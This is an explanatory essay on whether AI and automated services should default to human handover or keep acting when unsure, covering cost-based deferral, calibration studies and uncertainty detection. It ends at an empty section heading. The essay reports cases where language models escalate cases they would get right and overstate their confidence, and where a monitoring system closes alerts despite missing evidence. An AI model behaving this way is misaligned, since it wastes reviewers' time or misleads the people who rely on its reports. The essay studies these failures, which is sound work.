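# Fail to Human or Fail to Automation: Which Way AI Should Fail in High-Stakes Services

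## What it means to fail toward a person or toward a machine

Automated systems land aircraft, drive taxis, sort emergency calls and screen security alerts, usually with some human involvement. Each will at some point face a case it cannot handle or lose a part it depends on. Its default then determines whether a person takes over, the machine carries on, or the service stops. "Fail to human" means that a case passes to a person by default when the system is unsure or faulty. "Fail to automation" is the opposite default, in which the machine acts or keeps control when it is unsure or when no person is available. Engineers were choosing how systems should fail long before AI, and an electric door lock shows the choice in its simplest form.

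A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks when the power fails, while a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, recommends fail-secure locks for most doors and generally requires them for animal research and biocontainment areas, where a power failure must not let unauthorized people in. But stairwell doors must unlock from the stair side when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails, because people escaping down a smoky stairwell may have to leave it on another floor.

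iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012) argues against making every lock fail-safe. A building that unlocks in every power cut exposes its occupants to intruders, and on a fire door the electric strike (the powered catch in the frame) must be fail-secure so that the door stays latched against the fire. Both labels describe only the side from which people enter. Most locks of either type let anyone inside walk out at any time, so a fail-secure door usually would not trap people in a burning room. Designers gave entering and leaving separate defaults because they feared a different harm in each direction.

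### The engineers' vocabulary

A *safe state* is a condition that a system can enter and hold without causing harm, such as a train at a standstill. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews how engineers use this and related terms, mainly in the car industry. It cites Kopetz, who wrote on the design of real-time computer systems, for the point that a safe state is a property of the object being controlled, not of the computer. A train running past a red signal is unsafe even if its computer is working perfectly, whereas a computer crash on a parked train harms nobody.

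A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state when something in it fails. In an old railway semaphore, for example, if the cable that raises the arm breaks, gravity drops the arm to "danger" and trains halt. *Fail-secure* means that a failure leaves access closed, as with the biocontainment door. A *fail-silent* component gives no output once it has failed. A wheel-speed sensor that goes dead is fail-silent, but one that keeps sending plausible but wrong speeds is not. When a component fails silently, the system loses its function unless a spare can supply it, but has no false readings from it to act on.

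*Fail-operational* systems keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. An aircraft a few metres above a runway in fog, for example, cannot stop where it is. DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, calls an automatic landing system fail-operational if, after a failure, the part that still works can complete the approach, the flare and the landing.

That ability has a limit. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) rules for landing in poor visibility, *CS-AWO* (2022), a fail-operational landing system that loses this capability through a first failure must keep working as a *fail-passive* one. If a fail-passive system fails, it leaves the aircraft in trim and on its flight path but does not finish the landing, so the pilot takes control. The same equipment therefore fails toward the machine at the first fault and toward the human at the next, a sequence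 that a single label for the whole system can hide.

The labels are also used inconsistently. In some of the automotive papers that Stolte and colleagues reviewed, a fail-operational system continues normal service after a fault. In others, it only has to keep going until it reaches a defined state. Möller and Hansson, writing on safety engineering, reserve "fail-safe" for a system designed not to fail, and use "safe fail" for what most engineers call fail-safe. Stolte and colleagues found no established normative definitions of these terms, and the main car-safety standards they checked don't define them. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers perhaps the most useful qualification, treating a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. For example, a lock that opens in a power cut can still jam if its bolt bends.

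In the lock and the semaphore, nothing has to detect the failure, because the loss of current or cable tension itself produces the response. AI software that misreads a medical scan has no such automatic trigger. Some part of the software must detect that the reading is doubtful before it can fail toward anyone, and that part may be as faulty as the rest. Calling a machine "unsure" means that an estimate of the risk of error has risen above a level the designers set.

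### Defaults and the mistakes that nobody notices

Computer security has its own version of the locked door. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper of 1975, listed eight principles for controlling who may read or change stored data. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is *fail-safe defaults*: base access on permission rather than exclusion. Nobody gets in unless a rule admits them. (In a locksmith's terms this default is fail-secure. The word "safe" changes sides because the harm is now a leak and not a trapped person.)

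Saltzer and Schroeder argue that the designers of a large system will think some items through badly, and the default will then decide who can access those items. They add that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have had access, which they call "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". An error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in someone who should have been refused, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

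Suppose a hospital lets only listed staff open patient records, and a clerk forgets to add a new nurse. The nurse cannot open a chart and telephones the help desk within the hour. Now suppose the hospital instead opens every record to every account not on a blocked list, and the clerk forgets to block a contractor who has left. The contractor can read charts for months because, unlike the nurse, the contractor has no reason to report the mistake.

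The argument was originally about files, but it also applies to dividing work between machines and people. An operator can list the kinds of case the machine may decide alone and send everything else to staff. Gaps in that list send staff too many easy cases, which they notice and complain about. Alternatively, the operator can list the cases that must go to staff and leave the rest to the machine. A gap in this list leaves the machine deciding a case that a person should have seen, and the result looks just like the thousands of cases the machine was right to keep. A missed deferral, meaning a case the machine kept although the rule said it should go to a person, is hard to spot for the same reason.

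*What Is Fail Toward a Human?*, a glossary entry by D3 Security, which sells automated alert screening, describes a security monitoring system that investigates an alert but cannot reach part of the evidence because a query fails or a password has expired. The system finds nothing bad in the evidence it could reach and closes the alert, so no analyst ever sees it. The entry adds that a system that handles 10,000 alerts a day and is right 99% of the time is wrong 100 times a day. D3 Security uses this reasoning to sell its product, but the reasoning does not depend on the product.

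The principle's weakness is that a refusal protects only against the harm its designers had in mind. If a clerk's mistake stops a nurse from opening a chart during a cardiac arrest, the nurse notices immediately, but the patient is still harmed. Similarly, staff may notice that they are receiving too many referrals and not have time to deal with them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

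### Two triggers and three responses

People often use "fallback" for two different events without distinguishing them. In one, the machine is unsure or broken. In the other, the person who should be doing the job is absent or has too much to do, and the machine may be working well. Either event can lead to any of the three responses.

| What has gone wrong | A person responds | A machine responds | The service stops |
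|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is unsure or broken | A fail-passive landing system fails and the pilot takes control | One part of a fail-operational landing system fails and the remaining part completes the landing | A semaphore cable breaks, the arm drops to "danger" and trains halt |
| The person is absent or overloaded | The captain falls ill and the co-pilot flies the aircraft | Emergency calls surge and software diverts the non-urgent ones | A gardener lets go of a mower's safety lever and the blade stops |

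The emergency-call example comes from New Orleans. According to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), the AI triage diverts non-urgent calls during surges, such as when many drivers report the same rush-hour crash. Carbyne's *Human-Centered AI*, a product page from the tool's maker, describes the job as picking out redundant reports from bystanders. High call volume triggers the software, regardless of any doubt about a particular call.

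"Fail to automation" covers both cells in the machine column, but they deserve different amounts of suspicion. When staff are busy, software that takes the fortieth report of the same crash may be well within its competence. Software that continues with a case it has itself flagged as doubtful deserves more suspicion, because the doubt is about that very case. An operator who promises that the AI steps in only when staff are busy has not said what the AI does with a call it cannot understand.

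Both triggers can also fire at once. The New Orleans article warns that AI agents may fail to understand callers with strong accents or dialects, and such a caller may well ring during a surge. A rule for doubtful cases would send the call to a dispatcher, while a rule for surges would move it away from one. A service that wrote the two rules separately has not decided which applies to this caller. A robotaxi in a similar situation can at least pull over and reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. An emergency line has no equivalent, because stopping the service harms the caller. The choice of default should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which a table of triggers does not show.

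The distinction between failing toward a person and failing toward a machine is less clear in practice. The person who responds can be the user rather than an employee. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a guideline for designers of AI products, gives the example of an assistant that can place phone calls and is unsure which Bill its user means. The assistant asks the user, which is less trouble than calling the wrong Bill. The guideline also allows a system to offer a reduced service when in doubt, which falls between carrying on and stopping. Car engineers use the term *fail-degraded* for something similar, a system that continues after a fault with lower performance.

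### Where the phrases come from

"Fail to human" and its variants are practitioners' terms, and no standard appears to define them. The clearest definition is in a July 2026 glossary entry from the vendor D3 Security, which covers only automated security investigations. Under that definition, an investigation that cannot retrieve the evidence it needs goes to a person and never reaches a verdict on its own. The entry distinguishes this rule from the better-known "human in the loop", which describes where human approval sits in normal operation rather than what happens when an investigation breaks down. A company can have human approval without failing toward a human, for example if staff approve every closure but their screen doesn't show that half the evidence was missing. "Fail to automation" seems to lack even a vendor's definition, though the practice is common.

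Microsoft's design pattern *Fall back to other strategies* recommends that a system fall back to either another automated solution or a human when it reaches a set threshold. The automated solution may be an older technology or a simpler version of the same model, and users may not notice the switch. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), a research paper on language models, combines both options in one pipeline. A model that answers without extended reasoning takes every query first. If its confidence is above an upper cutoff, it answers. If its confidence is between the upper and lower cutoffs, it passes the query to a slower reasoning model, which can in turn defer to a human expert. At or below the lower cutoff, the query goes straight to the expert, which the paper calls "failing fast".

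Looser usage hides some of these differences. In a Fortune commentary, *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026) wants companies to build human judgment into automated workflows before the automation goes too far. The headline combines stopping and calling a human, which the table treats as separate responses. A machine that does both needs a safe state to wait in and somebody to answer, and a design may supply only one. *Designing for Failure & Recovery*, an anonymous playbook from Agentic AI Wiki, separates the responses more carefully, though it carries little authority. Its advice is to "fail closed on consequences, fail open on capability". An AI agent that is uncertain about spending money or sending a message should do less. An agent that has only lost a tool should return partial results, labelled as such, or hand the task back to a person with the work so far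 intact.

Human fallback is the most vaguely described part of the arrangement. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policy documents often invoke human fallback but seldom specify it. It proposes asking any institution whether it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. For software, an engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), advises designers to define human override as a state that the system can enter, not merely a condition it can fail into. Without that definition, there is no record of which trigger fired, what information was passed across, who took charge or what that person decided, so investigators have to guess after an accident.

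## How to choose the direction of failure

A doubtful case can go to a person or stay with the machine, and either choice can end in a mistake. To choose between them, an operator has to compare what the mistakes cost. Let p be the machine's chance of error on a particular case and q the person's chance of error on the same case. L is the loss from an error, C the cost of the person's time, and D the harm from delay while the case waits. If the machine keeps the case, the expected cost is pL. If a person takes it, the expected cost is qL + C + D. Deferral, in which the system passes the case to a person, is therefore better when

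p − q > (C + D) / L

The left side is how much less likely the person is than the AI to get the case wrong. The right side is the cost of asking the person divided by the cost of an error.

Suppose an operator counts an error as a loss of 1,000, the person's time as 5 and the harm from the wait, D, as 5, all in the same unit. If the person gets 2% of such cases wrong, the system should defer when p is above 0.02 + 10/1,000, or 0.03. If a longer wait raises D to 95, the threshold rises to 0.02 + 100/1,000, or 0.12. A case with p = 0.08 then stays with the machine instead of going to a person, although neither's accuracy has changed. D also depends on what else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that every question competes for the same person's attention.

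### Chow's reject option

The rule extends a much older one for pattern-recognition systems, which assign each item to a class. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, considered systems that may also "reject" an item, meaning that they decline to classify it. Chow's rule is to reject an item when the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − t, where the threshold t depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. If an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c, the best t is simply c. No other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections, provided the probabilities are right. (*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the guarantee fails when they are only rough estimates, which in practice they always are.)

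*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "positive", so the system only has to place each case in the right range, which is easier than estimating the exact probability.

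Chow's c is a single penalty for everything that follows a rejection. The cost rule splits it into c = q + (C + D)/L, so the thresholds of 0.03 and 0.12 in the example are two values of c. The split is useful because the parts change for different reasons: staff get tired, queues grow and some cases matter more than others. Chow's rule can accommodate these changes, since *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which c may differ from case to case.

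Two later papers derive the same comparison for one model handing work to another. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best policy passes a case on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using it. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one partway through its work. Shaikh adds that continuing for another step has some value, because the extra evidence may settle the doubt without help. A triage program that could ask the caller one more question is in the same position, and a rule that ignores the value of asking may hand the call over too early.

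*Removable Defects* (2026) concludes from Chow that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change. If L in the example rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 0.03 to 0.021.

Language models, however, have escalation thresholds that nobody chose. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions drawn from records such as hotel bookings, loan applications and Wikipedia comments. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical predictor was on similar cases, then asked it either to act on its own prediction or to escalate to a human. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B,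 which tended to escalate even when it was very likely to be right. Neither model size nor architecture predicted the threshold.

The researchers told one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the correct threshold. Its share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%, and after training on worked cost calculations the model was almost perfect. The researchers supplied the accuracy figures, so the near-perfect score shows that a model can learn to apply the rule, but not that it can estimate p. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with its sibling model and set no threshold could turn a cautious service into a bold one without changing any written policy.

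### Adding the option to stop

Stopping has a cost too, which we can call S. It covers the passenger who arrives late, the blocked lane or the patient who goes home without an answer. The system should choose whichever is smallest of pL, qL + C + D and S. With S = 60, the example becomes:

| | Machine decides | Person decides | Service stops | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait (D = 5) | 1,000p | 30 | 60 | The machine up to p = 0.03, then a person |
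| Long wait (D = 95) | 1,000p | 120 | 60 | The machine up to p = 0.06, then stop |

There is never a reason to stop with the short wait. The long wait removes any reason to defer, and the machine should instead stop at 0.06. An operator who compared the machine only with the person would have let it continue to 0.12.

The gap widens when nobody is available to answer. Once D passes 975 in the example, under the two-way rule the machine would keep even a case it was certain to get wrong, because waiting would do as much harm as the error. Stopping is then the only protection, and it requires a safe state. An aircraft about to land has none, and on an emergency line S may be close to L. A safe state also makes human help more useful, since a parked car can wait for an answer at little further risk.

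### Time, reversibility and the person's skill on hard cases

The time a person has to respond to similar warnings varies widely between industries. *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (Inagaki, 2006) compares collision warnings in aircraft and cars. An airliner's collision-avoidance system warns the pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and they are expected to respond within 5 seconds. A car's forward-collision warning leaves the driver a few seconds at most, so a handover can use up all the time available to avoid the crash. In a Japanese analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions, 37.9% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered. The sample leaves out every driver who reacted and avoided a crash, so this figure is not q, but it does show that inaction is a common form of human failure.

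The right direction can even change within a single take-off. If an engine fails on the runway, the crew should abort below a speed called V1 and continue above it, because beyond V1 the aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway. Of the accidents between 1959 and 1990 in which an aircraft ran off the end after an aborted take-off, 58% involved an inappropriate decision to abort above V1. Inagaki used a probability model to show that the pilot should decide well below V1, and that the computer should decide close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the warning is genuine. In between, who should decide depends on the situation. In a later simulator experiment, a clearer display that read "go" or "abort" reduced overruns when pilots kept control, but some still occurred. None occurred when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

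In the cost rule, L is larger when an error can't be undone. Staff can release a wrongly blocked bank payment that afternoon, so the loss is small, but nobody can take back a wrong injection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that AI agents get explicit human confirmation before any irreversible action, however confident they are. The cost rule doesn't quite support this, because raising L lowers the threshold toward q but never below it. Under the rule, a machine that makes fewer errors than the person would handle even irreversible cases. Confirmation still makes sense because the person checks the machine's decision instead of replacing it, so an error goes through only if both miss it. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.02, that would happen once in a thousand cases if their mistakes were independent.

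The human's mistakes are probably not independent of the AI's. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without the AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions.

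The same experiment provides a rare measurement of q, the clinicians' error rate, on the cases the machine would hand over. It was 0.38, far higher than the 0.02 in the worked example. Deferral was still worthwhile because the researchers had used the known diagnoses to select predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. A deployed system has to flag doubtful cases without those diagnoses. If the machine erred on 30% of the cases it flagged and clinicians erred on 38% of them, each handover would take staff time and make the outcome worse on average.

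The clinicians also withheld needed treatment more often when the screen showed that the model "defers to you" than when they had no AI at all. For this condition, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment, so using one value of L for all errors would hide the damage. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat deferral as a default safety mechanism. That seems right, although written cases can't show what clinicians would do at a bedside.

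A machine's confidence is an incomplete guide to which cases it should hand to a person. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence is enough if the second decider is equally reliable on every case, but it can fail if that decider is a specialist or if the case is so noisy that nobody can do better than chance. A dispatcher who speaks the caller's language is a specialist in this sense, and a scan too blurred for the software may also be too blurred for the radiologist. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), sorting cases by the machine's uncertainty beat both full automation and human effort alone, but sorting them by separate predictions of machine error and human error did better still.

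### Should a person always be the default?

Because these quantities are so hard to estimate, a blanket rule of sending every doubtful case to a person is attractive. One attraction is accountability. Under the principles of human-centred automation developed in aviation, the human must be in command because the human bears ultimate responsibility for safety. It would be unfair to hold pilots responsible for an aircraft they could not control.

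An operator that sets these numbers itself has a reason to underestimate the loss and keep more cases with the machine, because it bears C while much of L falls on passengers, patients and callers. A fixed rule leaves less room for that. Negligence law partly addresses the problem through the Learned Hand formula, B < P × L, under which a party should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the loss. If B is C + D and P is p − q, this is the same as the cost rule, except that a court can correct the operator's figures after an accident. An article in JOLT Digest, an online Harvard Law School publication, applies the formula to human oversight of medical AI and argues that the mere presence of a human is not enough. It proposes duties for both the company that deploys a system and the one that develops it.

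Unfamiliar situations strengthen the case for people. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a list, edited by Fitts in 1951, that includes improvising and exercising judgement among the things people do better than machines. The list compared people with the machines of the 1950s, and some of its other entries are outdated. But a system's estimate of p deserves the least trust in a case unlike anything in its training data, so the cost rule is least reliable in the situations where the system most needs it.

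The rule also relies on averages. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that expected performance is a weak guide when rare disasters account for most of the harm. Suppose one error in every thousand causes a loss of 1,000,000 and the rest cause a loss of 1,000, as before. The average loss roughly doubles, but the threshold in the short-wait example moves only from 0.03 to 0.025. An operator who could not accept even one such disaster would want something stricter. Dai and colleagues recommend testing decisions against the worst plausible conditions. Their fallback can be either a person or a more conservative automatic policy.

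Consent needs separate consideration because the cost rule is based on errors, not on what people agreed to. A patient may accept a doctor's mistake as a risk of treatment but object to the same mistake from software. In its advice on fallbacks, Microsoft suggests that designers consider telling users which method is in use or letting them switch, particularly when the stakes are high. This supports giving people a choice more than it supports a human default, since some might prefer the machine.

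The main objection to always defaulting to a human is that it assumes the person has the time and ability to do better than the automation. Drivers who never touch the brake and pilots who abort too late are counterexamples. Accountability doesn't justify the rule in such cases, because someone who receives control two seconds before a crash takes the blame without having effective control. Even Billings, the NASA researcher whose work shaped the aviation principles, wrote that automation should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations", and Inagaki observes that nobody had yet clarified what those situations were.

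Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, emphasizes design choices made before deployment and challenges the intuition that higher stakes always call for tighter human control. The arithmetic supports that challenge in emergencies, where delay does more harm as the stakes rise. If D is always a tenth of L, the threshold can never fall below q + 0.10, however large L becomes.

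Adding a person does not reliably improve results. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) cites a 2024 synthesis of evidence in which combinations of humans and AI often did no better than the better of the two alone. The combination may still help in some services, but an operator would have to show that theirs is one of them.

### Is "deny access" safe in a car or a plane?

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses any request that nobody has permitted, may not work as a universal rule. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci argues that it rests on an unstated assumption that people use the system to obtain information. If a request for more information fails, the user still has whatever they had before, and Massacci sees no obvious harm in that. But software now also controls heaters,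 cars and aircraft, where a user who asks for permission is usually trying to override what the machine is doing. A refusal lets the machine continue, which the user experiences as a loss of control even though it may be a normal state for the software.

Massacci's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled against software acting on faulty sensor data. He also describes an attack that cut off the internet connection of a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. The heaters rebooted to restore the connection, failed, rebooted again and eventually shut down. Residents had a freezing week before engineers disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall. This example supports the argument only indirectly, because the engineers were never locked out. Massacci's point is that things might have been worse if the software had blocked their access.

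Nuclear power is a harder case because designers withhold control from operators on purpose. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls for safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and to need no human action for about that long. Operators should be able to start a safety function but not cancel a correct one. So "deny control" can be a sound default for a physical system, at least when it stops operators from cancelling a safety function that is needed.

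That rule depends heavily on the word "correct". If a faulty sensor shuts down a reactor that was running normally, the plant loses output but reaches a stable condition. If a faulty sensor makes software push an aircraft's nose down, the action itself is dangerous. Refusing an override is therefore reasonable when the automatic action leads to a safe state even if it was unnecessary, and dangerous otherwise. This distinction is better than Massacci's between information and control, because the nurse locked out of a chart during a cardiac arrest wanted only information and the refusal was still dangerous.

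His argument doesn't justify making "grant control" the default because, as he acknowledges, a remote link through which an experienced pilot could rescue an aircraft might also let a terrorist crash it. He does show that somebody has to choose the default, and that official guidance has often skipped that choice. A US Department of Homeland Security catalogue he cites tells organisations to select an appropriate failure mode, such as "fail open or fail close", but gives no method for selecting one.

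### What is general and what depends on the hazard

The principle's general requirement is that a machine in doubt should continue only if someone has compared continuing with the alternatives for that kind of case and found it less harmful. The lack of a rule for the case is not a reason to continue. When the comparison is close or the data are poor, Saltzer and Schroeder's other observation can decide the matter by favouring the mistake that people will notice, which here is an unnecessary deferral. That favours deferring to a person by default wherever there is time to ask and no evidence that the person does worse on those cases.

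Everything else depends on the hazard, including the threshold, the destination and who may override whom. A robotaxi that cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals can stop and ask a remote worker. If a child runs into the road, the same robotaxi should brake without asking anyone. If the cabin fills with smoke, it should pull over and let the passengers open the doors themselves, even if its software still classes the trip as under way.

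## How a system detects that it is unsure

A robotaxi must detect that it cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals before it can request help with them. If its software classifies a raised palm as a friendly wave with 97% probability, the car drives on, and the remote worker who could have corrected the error never sees the case. The cost rule depends on p, the machine's chance of error, but no system has access to the true p. It has to rely on a signal that tends to appear when it is about to be wrong, so a rule to defer when unsure fails whenever an error occurs without that signal.

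### Fixed rules

The simplest signals come from rules that need no estimate of probability. An operator can send a call to a dispatcher whenever the caller says "not breathing", refuse any trip outside the mapped area, or treat a camera as failed if it has sent no new image for half a second. Staff can read and test these rules, which still work when the model's confidence estimates are badly wrong because they don't depend on those estimates.

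Rules work only for cases that somebody thought of beforehand. A keyword rule for "chest pain" misses the caller who says an elephant is sitting on his chest, and it flags the caller who says she has no chest pain. Scope limits have this problem less if they follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice and list what the machine may handle.

Rules can also cover actions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that examines an AI agent's next step before the agent takes it. If the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority, the checkpoint blocks the step and the case goes to clarification, a further check or a handoff.

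### The model's own confidence

A classifier usually computes a probability for each possible answer, and the system can defer when the highest one is too low. With a language model, developers can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or they can ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Sometimes they can only ask, because the company that provides the model does not expose the probabilities. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*.

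According to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models typically rate their confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five, possibly because they imitate people. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that a model learns from text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

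*Calibration* is the match between confidence and results. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers in which it is 80% confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that they were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, while on easy ones the models were often underconfident. In the hardest version of one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a year of the truth. Their estimates averaged 34.2%, but only 9.6% of the guesses were that close. Overconfidence is most harmful on hard cases because those are the cases deferral mainly exists to handle.

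Researchers often summarize calibration with one number, the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave AI agents 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each, with a folder of documents to search. In the harder version, the folder also held irrelevant documents. In that version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 81 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 93.5, and got 72 of them (89%) right. It gave 26 answers a confidence in the 80s, averaging 85.4, and got 17 of them (65%) right. Its expected calibration error across all answers works out at about 10 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it is about 19, because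 that model gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90 and got 19% of those wrong. Both calibration errors are probably somewhat too high, since the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over details such as date format.

Miscalibration changes the threshold without anyone deciding to change it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in an agent's confidence shifts its effective threshold by the same amount. If an agent overstates its chances of success by ten percentage points, and is told to act only above 90%, it will act when its actual chances are above 80%.

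A model's bias in estimating its own accuracy varies with the subject, which makes it harder to correct than a constant bias. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the accuracy estimates of eight models from how often the models escalated when given no accuracy figure. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an implied accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But its implied accuracy was up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

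Calibration also varies between medical specialties. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. The average calibration error was 4.1 points for skin conditions and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that checked only the overall figure could set a confidence threshold that works in one department but lets through many confident mistakes in another.

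Perfect calibration may not help a system decide when to defer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Its calibration error is zero, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, for example as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

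Developers can correct a model's overconfidence by rescaling its confidence ratings against cases with known answers, so that a 98 becomes an 82. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test, rescaling would make the ratings accurate on average but leave them almost the same for every answer.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases the machine keeps, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. Requiring more confidence lowers coverage and, if the signal is any good, lowers selective risk too. Fable 5's answers in the harder version of Sánchez's test show the trade-off:

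| Machine keeps answers with confidence of | Coverage | Errors kept | Selective risk | Sent to people | Of those, machine was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 118 of 118 (100%) | 23 | 19.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 112 (95%) | 18 | 16.1% | 6 | 1 |
| 80 or more | 107 (91%) | 18 | 16.8% | 11 | 6 |
| 90 or more | 81 (69%) | 9 | 11.1% | 37 | 23 |

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 80 would send staff only five more answers, all of them right, though five answers are too few to prove much. With a cutoff of 90, staff would review 37 answers to find 14 errors, and nine errors would still get through. With another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same cutoff would send staff only five of 123 answers, and 22 of the 26 errors would get through.

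Which row of the table to choose depends on the costs, as it does under Chow's rule. In the earlier worked example, the threshold was a 3% chance of error when the wait was short and 12% when it was long. Fable 5 was wrong in 11% of the cases where it was most confident, so people should take even those cases when the wait is short, but the machine should keep them when it is long.

Four more of Fable 5's answers had no confidence rating, and all four were wrong. A program that defers when confidence is below 90 might act on them, because a blank is not below 90, while a program that acts only when confidence is at least 90 would send them to a person. The two rules look equivalent, but the better one is again the one that requires a condition to be met before acting, rather than before deferring.

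### Disagreement between models

If two models give different answers to the same question, at least one is usually wrong, so the system can detect a likely error without relying on either model's confidence. Agreement is harder to interpret. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested how reliable it is on messages from patients. Two models were fairly reliable when both recommended self-care, but not when both recommended an urgent review by a clinician. The messages included only 26 emergencies, too few to establish whether agreement is a safe guide in those cases.

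Agreement between models would be strong evidence that an answer is right if their mistakes were independent. Two models that each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong would then both be wrong on 4% of them, and comparing their answers would miss only those errors. Sánchez compared models from six companies and found that their errors were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional correction. With those correlations, the two models would both be wrong on about 11% or 7% of questions, respectively. Buying a second model from another company therefore helps, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

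### Unfamiliar input

Detectors of unfamiliar input examine the case instead of the model's answer. A typical detector measures how far a new image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation, and flags the image if the distance is large. A car whose software was never trained on snow could then request help even though the software rates the road ahead as clear with 99% confidence. Such a detector is useful because a model's confidence is least informative on unfamiliar input. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* notes that a model's self-assessment gets worse when the data change, even if it works on familiar kinds of data.

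A detector that flags unfamiliar cases can make mistakes in both directions. It may flag an ambulance in a new colour scheme, which is unusual but easy to recognise. It would probably miss a heart attack that feels like indigestion, because the case resembles thousands of harmless ones in the training data.

The problem is especially awkward in health care. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, warns that each new patient might differ from the training data. A detector strict enough to catch every difference would flag everyone. The report also points out that the true answer isn't available while a system is running, so an engineer can adjust a detector using old cases but can't yet tell whether it was right to flag a new one.

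### Conformal prediction

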